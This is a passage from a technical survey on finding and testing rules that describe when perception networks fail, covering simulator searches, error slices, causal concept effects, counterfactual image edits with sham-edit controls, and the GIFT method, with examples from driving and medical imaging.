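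The team tested SEDE on three networks that monitor people inside a car, using simulators from its industrial partner, IEE Sensing. Two classify which way a person's head is turned, and the third locates 27 points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth. A carmaker might use them to detect a drowsy driver. None of them processes road images, and the team explains that it had no industrial case study with such images.

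The first of SEDE's four steps sorts the failures using HUDD, an earlier method by the same group. For each real image the network got wrong, HUDD works backwards from the output to calculate how much each internal neuron contributed to it, producing a table called a heatmap. HUDD then groups images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that similar internal activity indicates a common cause. This produced 31 clusters for the three networks. Before SEDE, engineers had to inspect each cluster and guess what its images had in common, so they might notice that all the heads were turned left but overlook the angle of the light.

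The second step is an evolutionary search in the simulator. The software begins with random scenes, each a list of values for head angle, lamp position and so on. It repeatedly mixes and alters the values, renders the results and keeps the scenes that best meet a target. SEDE runs three searches for each cluster:

1. The first looks for varied images whose heatmaps fall within the cluster.
2. The second looks for an image close to each of these on which the network fails.
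3. The third looks for an image as close as possible to each failing image on which the network succeeds.

The near-identical pairs help to locate the boundary. If the network fails with the head turned by 51 degrees and succeeds at 49 degrees, the limit must lie near 50. Random images would seldom fall so close to it. The searches are slow because each image took 20 seconds to render in the simpler simulator and 100 seconds in the more detailed one. The three searches together took about 80 and 400 hours respectively.

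In the third step, an algorithm called PART derives rules from the failing and passing images. It builds part of a decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images and repeats the process on the rest. One published rule predicts a failure when the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees, at which point one eye is barely visible.

PART ignores any parameter whose values are the same in failing and passing images. When everyone in a failing cluster is looking up, the people in the corresponding passing images are too, so the rule omits the upward angle. SEDE therefore adds the range of each missing parameter among the failing images. These added conditions describe the cluster more completely, but no comparison shows that they contribute to the failure. The finished rule does not distinguish them from the conditions that PART found by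 comparing failing and passing images.

In the fourth step, the team used each cluster's rule to generate 50 images and retrained the network with them. The team obtained usable rules for 26 of the 31 clusters. The search found no matching images for four of the others and no failing images for the fifth, possibly because the people in that cluster's real images wore jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. To test the rules, the team generated 500 images matching each one and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random simulated images.

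| Network | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images matching a rule | Accuracy on real images before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head direction, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 51.65% → 56.15% |
| Head direction, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 51.03% → 69.68% |
| Points on the face | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 80.06% → 86.14% |

Accuracy was lower on the images matching each of the 26 rules, and the difference was statistically significant for 25 of them. The rules varied widely in precision, the share of matching images that the network got wrong. For the first network, the best rule had a precision of 93.8% and the worst had 20.2%, not much above the 13% failure rate on random images.

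Retraining with images generated using the rules raised the second network's accuracy by 18.65 percentage points, compared with 9.62 points for images that HUDD selected and 4.54 points for random simulated images. Both alternatives lowered the accuracy of the other two networks. The rules therefore helped the team generate more useful training images than either alternative provided.

The size of the gain is less certain. The real-image test set for the two head-direction networks consisted of 500 pictures of one person, and the training pictures all showed one other person. The team measured the gains on the same real test images whose failures had guided the search, and chose the best of three retrained networks by their accuracy on those images. HUDD and the random baseline had the same advantage, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than the absolute figures.

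Fahmy and colleagues call the conditions in their rules "hazard-triggering events" and refer to the draft version of ISO 21448. However, their experiments link these conditions only to wrong outputs from a component. None tested whether a misread head angle would lead a car to do anything dangerous.

### Error slices in recorded images

Road scenes have far more variable features than a face in front of a camera, and many developers have large archives of recordings but no simulator that matches them. Work on error slices starts from these recordings. A group of images is an error slice if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin. The set of all images that the network got wrong would meet this definition but explain nothing about the errors. A useful slice also needs images with something recognisable in common, and such groups are harder to find.

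Early methods grouped failures before describing them. They used a network to convert each image into a list of numbers, looked for clusters of failures among these lists, and had people or software describe each cluster. The descriptions were often vague or absurd. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes an example from earlier work, "a photo of skiing at sandal".

HiBug2 instead describes the images before it looks for failures. A language model that can also read images proposes attributes of the main object (such as visibility), the background (such as clutter) and the whole image (such as sharpness). It then gives every image a tag, or value, for each attribute. The software searches combinations of up to three tags and reports those with at least ten images and performance at least 0.2 below average. It measures detection performance by how well the detector's box overlaps the true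 one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of road images, and found between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each of four detectors. Some of these slices probably arose by chance. A detector that misses 10% of objects at random will still miss three or more in about 7% of random groups of ten, which puts the miss rate in those groups at least 20 points above the average. HiBug2 scores overlap instead of misses, so the exact share will differ, but a search through thousands of small groups is bound to find some that score badly by chance.

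The four detectors performed poorly on largely the same images. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of each detector's slices and found an average overlap of 86%, compared with 31% for three image classifiers. They conclude that detection failures result mostly from the difficulty of the task, for example because objects are small or hidden. If so, developers could use one detector's slices as a first list of candidates for another, but they would still have to test each candidate on the new system.

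HiBug2 can also suggest slices that the available images do not contain, by replacing one tag in a known error slice with a similar one. One detector's performance on 40 slices predicted this way was 64.6% below its average. Its performance was 18.0% below average on slices that the language model proposed from general knowledge, without any information about the detector, so the known failures were a much better guide to other weaknesses.

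### Errors in the descriptions

Methods that use tags depend on the tags being right. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change the average of a slice. That is plausible for a slice of a thousand images but less so for one of ten. Even in a large slice, frequent tagging errors can make a weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people in dark clothing and 5% of everyone else, and only 60% of the people tagged as wearing dark clothing really are. The miss rate for the tag will be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5%, or 26%, rather than 40%.

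Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this calculation. People check 60 images for each tag, and the software uses the estimated share of correct tags to estimate the true error rate. The team tested the correction on celebrity portraits with human labels. An image classifier failed to recognise 69% of the women wearing hats as people, often classifying the image as an artefact instead. The estimated error rate was 38% with automatic tags and 61% after the correction. The calculation assumes that wrong tags and wrong detections occur independently, but poor light could easily cause both, and the experiments showed that the assumption does not always hold.

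Their method also differs from HiBug2 in that safety experts define the features in advance from the ODD, so every slice combines terms that already appear in the safety documents. On driving images, the weak slices repeatedly involved people who were partly hidden, and people with certain skin and clothing colours. One of the two data sets contains many night scenes and the other many grey ones, so the slices alone cannot show whether the detector responds to the clothing or to its low contrast with the background. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge the problem of separating correlation from causation, and warn that a list of predefined features may be incomplete.

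### Failures described in sentences

A list of tags is too imprecise to describe some failures. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not distinguish a bicycle behind a parked car from one with a rider's legs in front of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore use full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", in *GH-ESD*, a method developed at Apple. They call each description a hypothesis about the detector's failures.

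The hypotheses come from two sources. A language model lists situations that are likely to be difficult for the task, and a second model describes regions of sample images, from which the first derives further hypotheses. The second model then examines each object and answers whether the hypothesis applies. Its answer is a score between 0 and 1, calculated from the raw values z that it assigns to the words "yes" and "no":

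c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

For example, if the values are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", c is 0.88. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more frequent as c rises. The software sorts the objects with a score above 0.5 and measures the error trend in successive groups. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest upward trend passes a threshold. This is more lenient than requiring steady growth, because one steep stretch is enough. A stricter version, which requires a strong and statistically significant correlation, identified the correct hypotheses about equally well.

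Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, because earlier ones consisted mainly of artificial classification problems. They ran four detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on more than 12,000 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these kinds. The team then replaced all other errors with the correct answer. This makes scoring easier, but in practice engineers may face many errors that belong to no recognisable group.

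On the detection part of the benchmark, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for each slice belonged to that slice. The figure was 63% for HiBug2, and 31% and 28% for two older methods. These percentages measure how accurately a method assigns objects to a slice, not how often the detector fails on those objects, which would be the precision of a failure rule.

The number of slices may matter more to an engineer. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, of which 74% matched a failure the experts had defined, and together they covered 90% of those failures. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched such a failure, and together they covered 71%. A safety team can discuss 102 sentences but would struggle to discuss 3,666 tag combinations. The comparison is weakened because the same language model wrote hypotheses for GH-ESD and judged whether the slices matched the experts' failures.

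Most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. Used alone, these hypotheses scored 62%, and those derived from the images scored 21%, compared with 73% for the full method on the same measure. GH-ESD therefore seems best at confirming weaknesses that an informed person might suspect, and may be less suited to finding a quirk of one network that nobody would think of.

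The test can also reject a plausible hypothesis. Errors did not rise consistently with the score for "very distant cars", so the method discarded that hypothesis. For cars largely hidden by trees, there were too few examples to decide. An engineer should record these two outcomes differently, because a lack of examples does not show that the detector detects these cars well.

Like Fahmy and colleagues, the team used its results for retraining. When it gave more weight to training images that matched the bicycle hypothesis, the detector's score for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100. Additional training on all bicycle images without the extra weight raised it only to 28.6. The hypothesis was evidently useful, but the improvement does not prove that the person in front of the bicycle caused the errors. Images with riders may also contain smaller bicycles or busier streets, and training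 on them would help with those.

### What a slice lacks

Engineers can use a rule over scene parameters to generate new tests of that rule. Kim and colleagues added a few conditions to a program and generated 500 new scenes to check them on, and they could have generated 5,000. A slice contains only recorded images, so engineers can search the archive for more matches but cannot produce a particular scene on demand, such as a pedestrian at 12 metres with the sun at 8 degrees.

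Scene parameters also give rules numerical thresholds. A rule such as "head turned by more than 50.34 degrees" gives a test engineer a boundary to examine from both sides, which a tag such as "poor lighting" does not. Interventions such as raising the sun are also easy in a simulator. Sorting recordings cannot separate the effect of low sun from that of long shadows if the two always occur together. Researchers have therefore begun to edit recorded images, or generate altered versions of them, to test or find rules without a simulator.

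Slices have the advantage of containing real images in roughly the proportions in which the test cars encountered them, so their coverage can help estimate how often a condition occurs on the road. The coverage of a Scenic rule instead reflects the distribution the programmer chose. For example, Kim and colleagues made all 14 weather types equally likely, so blizzards were as common as clear skies.

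When a condition is rare, data collected in real proportions contains few examples of it. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026), who works at the Volkswagen software company CARIAD, uses slices that engineers define with a language model's help before testing. Software ranks recorded frames by the number and importance of the risky conditions in them, so that people can examine the riskiest first. Of 1,000 frames, only two showed night or low light and three showed glare, and none of the 200 frames that the ranking selected showed glare. Such an archive would be almost useless for the low-sun example, and the method requires developers to report that gap alongside their results.

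In the main result, the share of selected frames with a "critical failure" rose from 34.0% under random selection to 98.5% under the ranking. Most of this increase follows from how Hüger defines a critical failure: a missed pedestrian in a frame that belongs to a risky slice. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames belonged to one, so random selection could hardly have exceeded 37%, while the ranking chose only frames from risky slices.

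### From perception errors to driving failures

Since 2022, language models have taken over much of the work of describing failures, as in HiBug2 and GH-ESD. Rules can also help while the car is driving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns "fuzzy" rules, whose conditions can be partly met, so light rain counts as partly rainy. These rules run alongside the perception model and predict when its output will become unreliable. A rule with 20% precision could be tolerable in a list that engineers review, but in a moving car it would raise four false alarms for every correct one.

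Two methods from 2026 start from failures of the whole driving system. *SPHINX* (2026) turns the description of a failure into a simulator program, much as Kim and colleagues did by hand when they refined a Scenic program. It rejects a generated scenario if the target failure no longer occurs. It also rejects scenes that are physically impossible or in which other vehicles break traffic rules, so that any unsafe outcome can be attributed to the driving system.

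*Bug2Scenario* (2026) gives a language model the record of a failed simulation, including the weather, the other road users and the outcome. The model outputs a structured explanation of the failure, a statement of its uncertainty and a list of the conditions that new scenarios should preserve. Software then builds and runs those scenarios.

These methods relate more directly to hazardous behaviour than rules about a detector's bounding boxes do. They also make the cause harder to isolate, because a collision may result from perception, prediction, planning or control, and some of the preserved conditions may not have contributed to it.

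## Testing a rule by changing the image

Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians more than 60 metres away and 2% of closer ones. Distant pedestrians cover fewer pixels, and at night they also receive less light from the headlights. If every distant pedestrian in the recordings looks small and dim and every near one looks large and bright, the data cannot show whether size or dimness causes the misses. This matters because a higher-resolution camera would help if the cause is size, and better headlights would help if it is dimness.

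An intervention changes one feature of an image and holds the rest fixed, so it can separate the effect of brightness from that of size. Engineers could brighten the distant pedestrians without enlarging them. If the detector then finds most of them, dimness contributed to the misses.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined a measure for such tests. The causal concept effect is the average change in a network's output when someone adds a named concept to images or removes it from them:

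CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

I is an image, f(I) is the network's output for it, and E is the average over images. C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The "do" means that someone set the concept to that value. Without it, the formula compares images that already contain the concept with images that do not:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

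Goyal and colleagues compared the two measures on simple images of a single bar, which a small network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one data set, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red, and the rest were green. A network that uses only orientation will classify about 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones as horizontal, which gives a ConExp of about 0.20. The measured value was 0.21, but recolouring the bars did not change the output, so the CaCE was 0.00. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, ConExp rose to 1.00 and CaCE to 0.58. The network now relied on colour, though less than the correlation suggested.

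For a driving example, suppose engineers add a long shadow to each of 100 roadside images that have none. The output f is 1 if the detector reports a pedestrian and 0 if it does not. Adding the shadow changes f from 0 to 1 in 30 images and leaves it the same in the other 70, so the CaCE is 30/100, or 0.30. With only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. A team that tests many concepts will also find some apparent effects by chance.

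Now suppose that the shadow changes the output to "pedestrian" in 15 images and to "no pedestrian" in another 15. The CaCE is (15 − 15)/100, or zero, although the shadow changed the output in as many images as before. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses CaCE to rank candidate explanations of image classifiers. It takes the absolute value of the whole sum, which does not prevent the cancellation, and interprets a value near zero as no effect. Taking the absolute value for each image before adding would give 0.30, but would hide the direction of the changes. The simplest solution is to report the number of changes in each direction.

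CaCE also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail when concepts exclude one another. Low sun and long shadows pose a related problem, because real shadows lengthen as the sun sinks. An engineer who lowers the sun in a simulator and lets the shadows lengthen measures their joint effect, which is what a car will encounter on the road. Switching off the shadows separately shows which of the two disturbs the detector, which is more useful for repairing it, but the resulting scene could not occur in reality.

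### Effect on the output and effect on errors

CaCE measures whether a concept changes the output, and an output can change without becoming wrong. If engineers remove the pedestrian from an image and the detector stops reporting one, the concept "pedestrian" has had a large effect and the detector has made no mistake. A failure rule needs a different quantity. Let x₀ be an image without the concept, x₁ the same image with it, and y(x) the correct answer for image x. Let e(x) be 1 if f(x) differs from y(x) and 0 if they agree. Then:

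Effect on the output = average of f(x₁) − f(x₀)

Effect on the error rate = average of e(x₁) − e(x₀)

In the first shadow example, the effect on the output was 0.30. If the 30 images with changed outputs contain no pedestrian, the shadow has produced 30 false detections, and the effect on the error rate is also 0.30. If all 30 contain a pedestrian whom the detector had missed, the shadow has corrected 30 errors, and the effect on the error rate is −0.30. A CaCE of 0.30 can therefore result from either a dangerous condition or a helpful one.

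In the second example, suppose that the 15 new detections are all false and the 15 lost detections were all real pedestrians. The effect on the output is zero, but the error rate rises by 30/100, or 0.30. A team that ranked concepts by CaCE would discard this concept, although it causes missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

If every image contains a pedestrian, every error is a missed detection, so e = 1 − f and the effect on the error rate is the effect on the output with its sign reversed. If no image contains a pedestrian, e = f and the two effects are equal. Changes in misses and false detections can cancel out only when a test mixes both kinds of image, so engineers should calculate the effect separately for each kind. They need both figures anyway, because a missed pedestrian and ghost braking are different hazards.

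Measuring the effect on the error rate requires the correct answer for the changed image as well as the original. When engineers add fog in a simulator, they know that the pedestrian is still on the road, so a missing detection is an error. A generative image editor might delete the pedestrian while adding the fog. The detector would then be right to report no pedestrian, but a team that reused the original label would count a miss.

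### Matching similar pedestrians

*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) tests whether the feature that defines a weak slice causes the weakness. In an early attempt to avoid the computation needed to render new scenes, it searches existing simulated images for pairs of pedestrians that differ only in that feature.

Their 7,394 images came from one town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained DeepLabv3+, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. They scored its performance on each of 24,424 pedestrians from 0 to 1, based on the overlap between the pixels it labelled as pedestrian and the correct ones.

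CARLA draws its pedestrians from a catalogue of human figures, and figures 9 and 23 had the lowest average scores. The network might have trouble with their appearance, or they might have stood farther away or behind more obstacles. To find out, the team compared each of them with the four figures that scored best. The software paired each pedestrian in the smaller group with the most similar one in the other group, based on distance, visible share, number of pixels, size of the bounding box and horizontal position. It discarded pairs that were not similar enough and averaged the differences in score over the rest.

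| Weak figure | Gap to the best figures, all pedestrians | Gap to the best figures, matched pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.156 to 0.183 | −0.027 to 0.051 |
| 23 | 0.176 to 0.203 | 0.221 to 0.240 |

Most of the gap for figure 9 disappeared, so the circumstances in which the figure appeared explain its low score better than its appearance does. More training images of it would probably have helped little. The gap for figure 23 grew slightly. That figure had only half as many training examples as the best figure, so more images might help.

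The paper calls the matched pedestrians counterfactuals, although they come from unaltered images. The comparison is better controlled but still correlational, because a feature missing from the list, such as contrast with the background, could differ within a pair. The analysis also left out every pedestrian with a score of zero. The network missed these pedestrians completely, and they matter most to a braking system. A direct test would replace figure 23 with another figure in the same scene, render the scene again and count the misses.

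### Re-rendering, editing and staging

Re-rendering gives engineers the most control because every parameter they don't change keeps its value. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) varied pedestrian size, clothing contrast or fog in a simulator while keeping the hardware and software the same. With weather and clothing contrast fixed, the system failed systematically for children. In 50% fog, it consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late, although there were only five runs for each type of pedestrian. Replacing an adult with a child may also change body proportions and gait as well as height, so scaling the same figure up and down would isolate size better.

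Engineers can also re-run a whole drive. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts from a simulated crash, removes some of the obstacles, runs the unchanged driving software again and checks whether the outcome is the same. The method doesn't need access to the software's internals. It assumes that removing one obstacle leaves the others where they were. That is reasonable for parked cars, but a cyclist who had swerved around a parked van would take a different path if the van were gone. Simulator results also depend on how closely the simulated images and sensor signals resemble real ones.

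Editing a photograph avoids part of that problem, because most of the image is real. A generative model receives the photograph with an instruction such as "put the sun low behind the pedestrian" and outputs a new image. The rest of the scene should stay the same, but nothing guarantees that it will. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes an edit that used the word "old" to age a man in a portrait. With one prompt the editor also gave him glasses, and with another it did not. Anyone using the image with glasses to test how age affects a classifier could have measured the effect of the glasses.

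Such side effects arise because the editor has learned from images in which certain things occur together. An editor asked for low sun might also dry the road or remove some of the traffic. The resulting error can be large. In one of the bar experiments by Goyal and colleagues, the true effect of colour was 0.39. Their generative model estimated it at 0.44 when it created both images of each pair from scratch, but at only 0.04 when it edited existing images. An engineer relying on the second estimate would have concluded that colour hardly mattered.

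Even a clean edit may not represent the physical change it is meant to simulate. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) makes this point about medical images, where changing the appearance of fluid around the lungs is not the same as intervening on the patient's disease. Likewise, painting glare onto a finished photograph does not reproduce the effect of strong light on a camera, which may shorten its exposure and darken the rest of the image.

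Physical tests remove these doubts about the image. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports tests in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, drove three cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a dummy crossing the road, varying the dummy's clothing and the lighting of the crossing. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of the runs, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips that marked its limbs, but both slowed substantially when it wore black and the high beams were on with no road lighting.

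The experiment found a hazard that experts could easily miss, since few people would have listed reflective clothing as a dangerous condition. It also measured braking, whereas most tests with edited images cover only a detector. The speed, the dummy and its path stayed the same between runs, but the headlight setting must also match, because on low beams the Honda did not slow for the black clothing either. A track test cannot show which component failed, and a dummy moves less naturally than a person. Track tests are also slow and expensive, and those that need low sun can run for only a short time each day.

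### Checking edits before using them

Generative editing takes little effort, so it is attractive for testing many rules, provided that someone checks the edits. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, describe a procedure called EDCT that automates this kind of test. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on 300 images, including 80 driving scenes. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. An image editor then changed something the explanation cited, for example by turning a red traffic light green, and the model answered again.

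Before using an edited image, EDCT outlines the object that should have changed and compares the two images pixel by pixel. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. EDCT retries each failed edit once, which fixes about a fifth of them, and excludes the rest. Two people checked 128 edits. The automatic result matched one person's judgment in 90% of cases and the other's in 95%, while the two people agreed with each other in 87%.

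The 30% limit is too generous for a pedestrian detector. A distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 pixels high covers about 0.1% of a full-HD image, so an editor could add or delete one elsewhere in the scene and still pass. For driving images, engineers would need to check separately that every other road user is still there and unchanged.

Ding and colleagues also explain why an unchanged answer need not be a fault. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise it after an editor removes the headlights. Similarly, if low sun and a dark coat are each enough to make a detector miss someone, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear harmless until engineers remove them together. The team therefore treats a failed test as evidence of a problem, but a passed test means only that the test found none.

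For one model, the team repeated the test with two image editors and two language models as judges. Changing the editor moved the consistency score by 0.01, for instance from 0.61 to 0.60, while changing the judge moved it by 0.06 to 0.08. The close agreement between editors is reassuring, but both could share the same fault. In a separate experiment, a model counted vehicles' axles correctly in 69.0% of original images and 34.5% of edited ones. Traces of the editing may have caused some of the drop, but the experiment included no comparison that would show how much.

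Excluding bad edits can bias the set of images that remains. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), 35.5% of edits passed the filters for one data set and 41.1% for the other. *TrafficImag* (2026), which generates altered videos of road traffic, based some of its results on only the 36 valid pairs out of 45. If edits fail more often for small or partly hidden pedestrians, the remaining images will show mainly large and visible ones, and the measured effect will apply only to them. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) therefore reports the share of proposed changes that produced a valid image. To count as valid, an edit must show the same place, stay within the intended area, look realistic and make a plausible change. For a failure rule, engineers should also report that share by distance and visibility.

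### Erasing lesions from medical images

A sham edit puts an image through the same editing process without making the change under test. If the output still changes, the editing process caused it. *Counterfactual Tests* includes such a control, in which the editor is told to preserve the image. Removing an object changed the answers more than this control did.

The most thorough use of sham edits so far comes from medicine. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, erased lesions, such as polyps and tumours, from 219 images and asked models whether a lesion was present. In a control version of each image, the same tool filled a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

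ESG = share of erased images with the lesion denied − share of control images with the lesion denied

A model counts as denying the lesion if it answers "absent" or refers the case to someone else. A model has an ESG of zero if it always gives the same answer or reacts only to traces of editing. Nine commercial models scored between 0.269 and 0.470 and still reported a lesion on 41% to 62% of the erased images. MedScope-4B, a small model the team trained on edited images, denied the lesion on 90.4% of the erased images and 14.6% of the control images, so its ESG was 0.758.

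Some lesions were still visible after being erased, so the models were sometimes right to report them. Two specialists examined 36 images edited with LaMa, the tool used in the main test, and saw the finding in 16. They also saw it in 17 of 36 images edited with another tool, Stable Diffusion. These results are interim because more radiologists are still reading the images. On the 20 LaMa images in which the specialists did not see the finding, the commercial models reported it 43.3% of the time, so the main conclusion still holds.

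The choice of editing tool affected some models more than others. The team repeated the edits on 125 cases with TELEA, an older algorithm that fills a gap from the surrounding pixels, and Stable Diffusion, which generates new content. Neither tool was used in training MedScope-4B.

| Model | ESG with TELEA | ESG with Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.560 | 0.392 |
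| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.296 | 0.352 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.256 | 0.256 |

A study that used only TELEA would have placed Gemini close to MedScope-4B, but with Stable Diffusion, Gemini was much closer to Claude. The two tools also moved the scores of Gemini and Claude in opposite directions, so no single correction factor could have replaced the second test.

The effect of the sham edit also depended on its position. In a test on an early version of the trained model, the team used TELEA to alter a ring around the intact lesion. The model reported no lesion in 20.3% of these images, compared with 12.6% when the edit was farther away. For a pedestrian detector, a sham edit in empty sky would probably underestimate the disturbance caused by an edit beside the pedestrian.

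### Controls for driving images

These results come from question-answering models and mostly medical images, so the percentages do not apply to a pedestrian detector, but the same controls can be used. Suppose engineers have 200 photographs of pedestrians and the detector misses 10 of them. After an image editor adds glare, it misses 50. The apparent effect on the error rate is (50 − 10)/200, or 0.20. The engineers then run the original photographs through the same editor without adding glare, and the detector misses 26. Editing alone therefore raises the error rate by (26 − 10)/200, or 0.08, which leaves 0.12 for the glare. This subtraction assumes that the editor leaves the same traces in both versions. Adding glare changes more of the image than the control edit does, so part of the remaining 0.12 may still come from the editing.

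A second editor with a different design helps to detect this. If the effect of glare is 0.12 with one editor and 0.02 with another, the result reflects the editors more than the detector. People who do not know which images are edited should also examine a sample to check that the pedestrian is still visible and that nothing else has changed.

Varying the strength of the change gives further evidence. Gurram and colleagues found that the early model reported no lesion in 4.2% of images after a sham edit far from the lesion, 19.6% after the tool erased half of the lesion, and 86.7% after it erased the whole lesion. Similarly, glare is a more convincing cause of misses if they increase as the glare gets stronger than if they jump at the faintest edit and then stay constant.

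Goyal and colleagues suggest checking the whole procedure with a concept that must have a strong effect, such as the presence of the pedestrian, and with one that should have none, such as a randomly assigned label. They warn that a procedure can pass both checks and still give a wrong estimate, but a failure suggests that the estimate is substantially wrong.

Results on edited images also need to be confirmed on unedited ones. Gurram and colleagues tested MedScope-4B on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair having one frame with a polyp and one without. The model lost the large advantage it had shown on edited images. It scored 0.243 on the equivalent measure, the same as the model it was built from, while Gemini scored 0.466. For the low-sun example, engineers could drive past a parked car with a dummy beside it at noon and again shortly before sunset. The two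 recordings would differ in shadows and colours as well as glare, but every pixel would come from the camera the detector uses on the road.

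## Finding rules in plain language with counterfactual images

Before engineers can test a rule by editing images, someone has to propose it. Candidate rules can come from error slices of recorded failures, from a language model's general knowledge, or from counterfactual images. To produce a counterfactual image, software makes the smallest change it can find that alters the network's output. The difference between the two versions is a clue to what the network relies on. If a classifier switches from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian" when a dark post appears beside the road, engineers have reason to test whether it mistakes such posts for pedestrians.

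A single pair of images is ambiguous, because the post might matter for its shape, colour or position. GIFT therefore collects many pairs, describes the differences in words and looks for a pattern. Zablocki and colleagues developed it at a research laboratory of the car-parts supplier Valeo, and published versions in 2024 and 2025 and the final one in 2026. In the final version, they call the resulting behaviour rules "hypotheses about the model's global decision rules".

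### From image pairs to candidate rules

The driving experiment shows how the method works on a classifier that takes an image of a street scene and outputs whether the car can turn right.

First, a generator called OCTET creates the counterfactual images. It represents a scene as separate objects that it can move, add, remove or restyle. It adjusts them step by step, guided by how the classifier's output responds to small changes, until that output switches from "can turn right" to "cannot turn right" or the reverse.

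Second, a vision-language model receives both images and lists the differences. For one pair, it listed added vehicles, including a bus, in the leftmost lane, better lighting in the middle of the road, and a slightly brighter building on the right. At most a few of these changes can have affected the classifier's output. The vision-language model also sometimes lists changes that are not in the images.

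Third, a language model receives all these change captions, along with the direction of each output change, and proposes recurring factors. The prompt describes the captions as noisy and labels the outputs only "class 0" and "class 1", so the model cannot infer the answer from the task's name. For the turning classifier, it proposed 13 factors, including dense traffic in the left lane, a wet road and a bright dashboard.

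### The correlation filter and the edits

Testing every candidate with edited images would be slow, so GIFT first discards those with little connection to the classifier's output. Another model looks at each image and answers whether the concept is present. The software then calculates the directed information:

DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c)

H(c), the entropy of the concept, measures the uncertainty about whether an image contains it. I(c; y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing the classifier's output y reduces that uncertainty. DI is 0% if the concept and the output are unrelated and 100% if the output always reveals whether the concept is present.

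Suppose the classifier outputs "cannot turn right" for 100 of 200 images. The left lane is busy in 80 of these and in 20 of the other 100. This concept is present in half of all images, so H(c) is 1 bit. Knowing the output leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the concept, so I(c; y) is 0.28 bits and DI is 28%. Suppose also that snow appears in ten of the "cannot turn right" images and in none of the others. Its DI is still 18%, although snow could explain only ten of the 100 decisions, so a high DI does not imply high coverage.

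For the candidates that remain, an image editor adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that contain it, and the software calculates the CaCE. In the 2025 version, Zablocki and colleagues no longer take the absolute value of the result, and they add a second measure, the probability of necessary and sufficient cause (PNS). For a given class, PNS is the share of all images in which adding the concept produces that class or removing it makes that class disappear. For a classifier with two classes:

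CaCE = PNS(class 1) − PNS(class 0)

In the earlier shadow example, 15 of 100 outputs changed in each direction. Both PNS values are 15%, so PNS shows the effect that cancels out in the CaCE.

Finally, people can combine candidates and measure the combination the same way. The team had hoped the language model could do this by itself, using the scores as feedback, but the first attempts were unsatisfactory.

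### Hidden rules among coloured shapes

Nobody knows the true rules of a real perception model, so the team first tested GIFT on classifiers whose rules it had chosen. The images came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders. The team trained 12 classifiers, using two types of network, ResNet and ViT, and six rules such as "contains a cyan object" or "contains a red metal object". The classifiers were right on 96.3% to 99.3% of the validation images, so each followed its intended rule closely.

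GIFT received about 100 image pairs for each classifier, with no information about what the classes meant, and the language model proposed between one and six rules. The true rule had the highest CaCE in 11 of the 12 cases. When separate descriptions of each image replaced the change captions, the language model proposed the true rule in only four cases. Both the 2024 and 2025 versions report these counts.

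In the remaining case, the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" for a classifier that looked for red metal objects. The researchers then tried combinations by hand. "Red object or metal object" had a CaCE of 17%, and "red metal object" had 62%.

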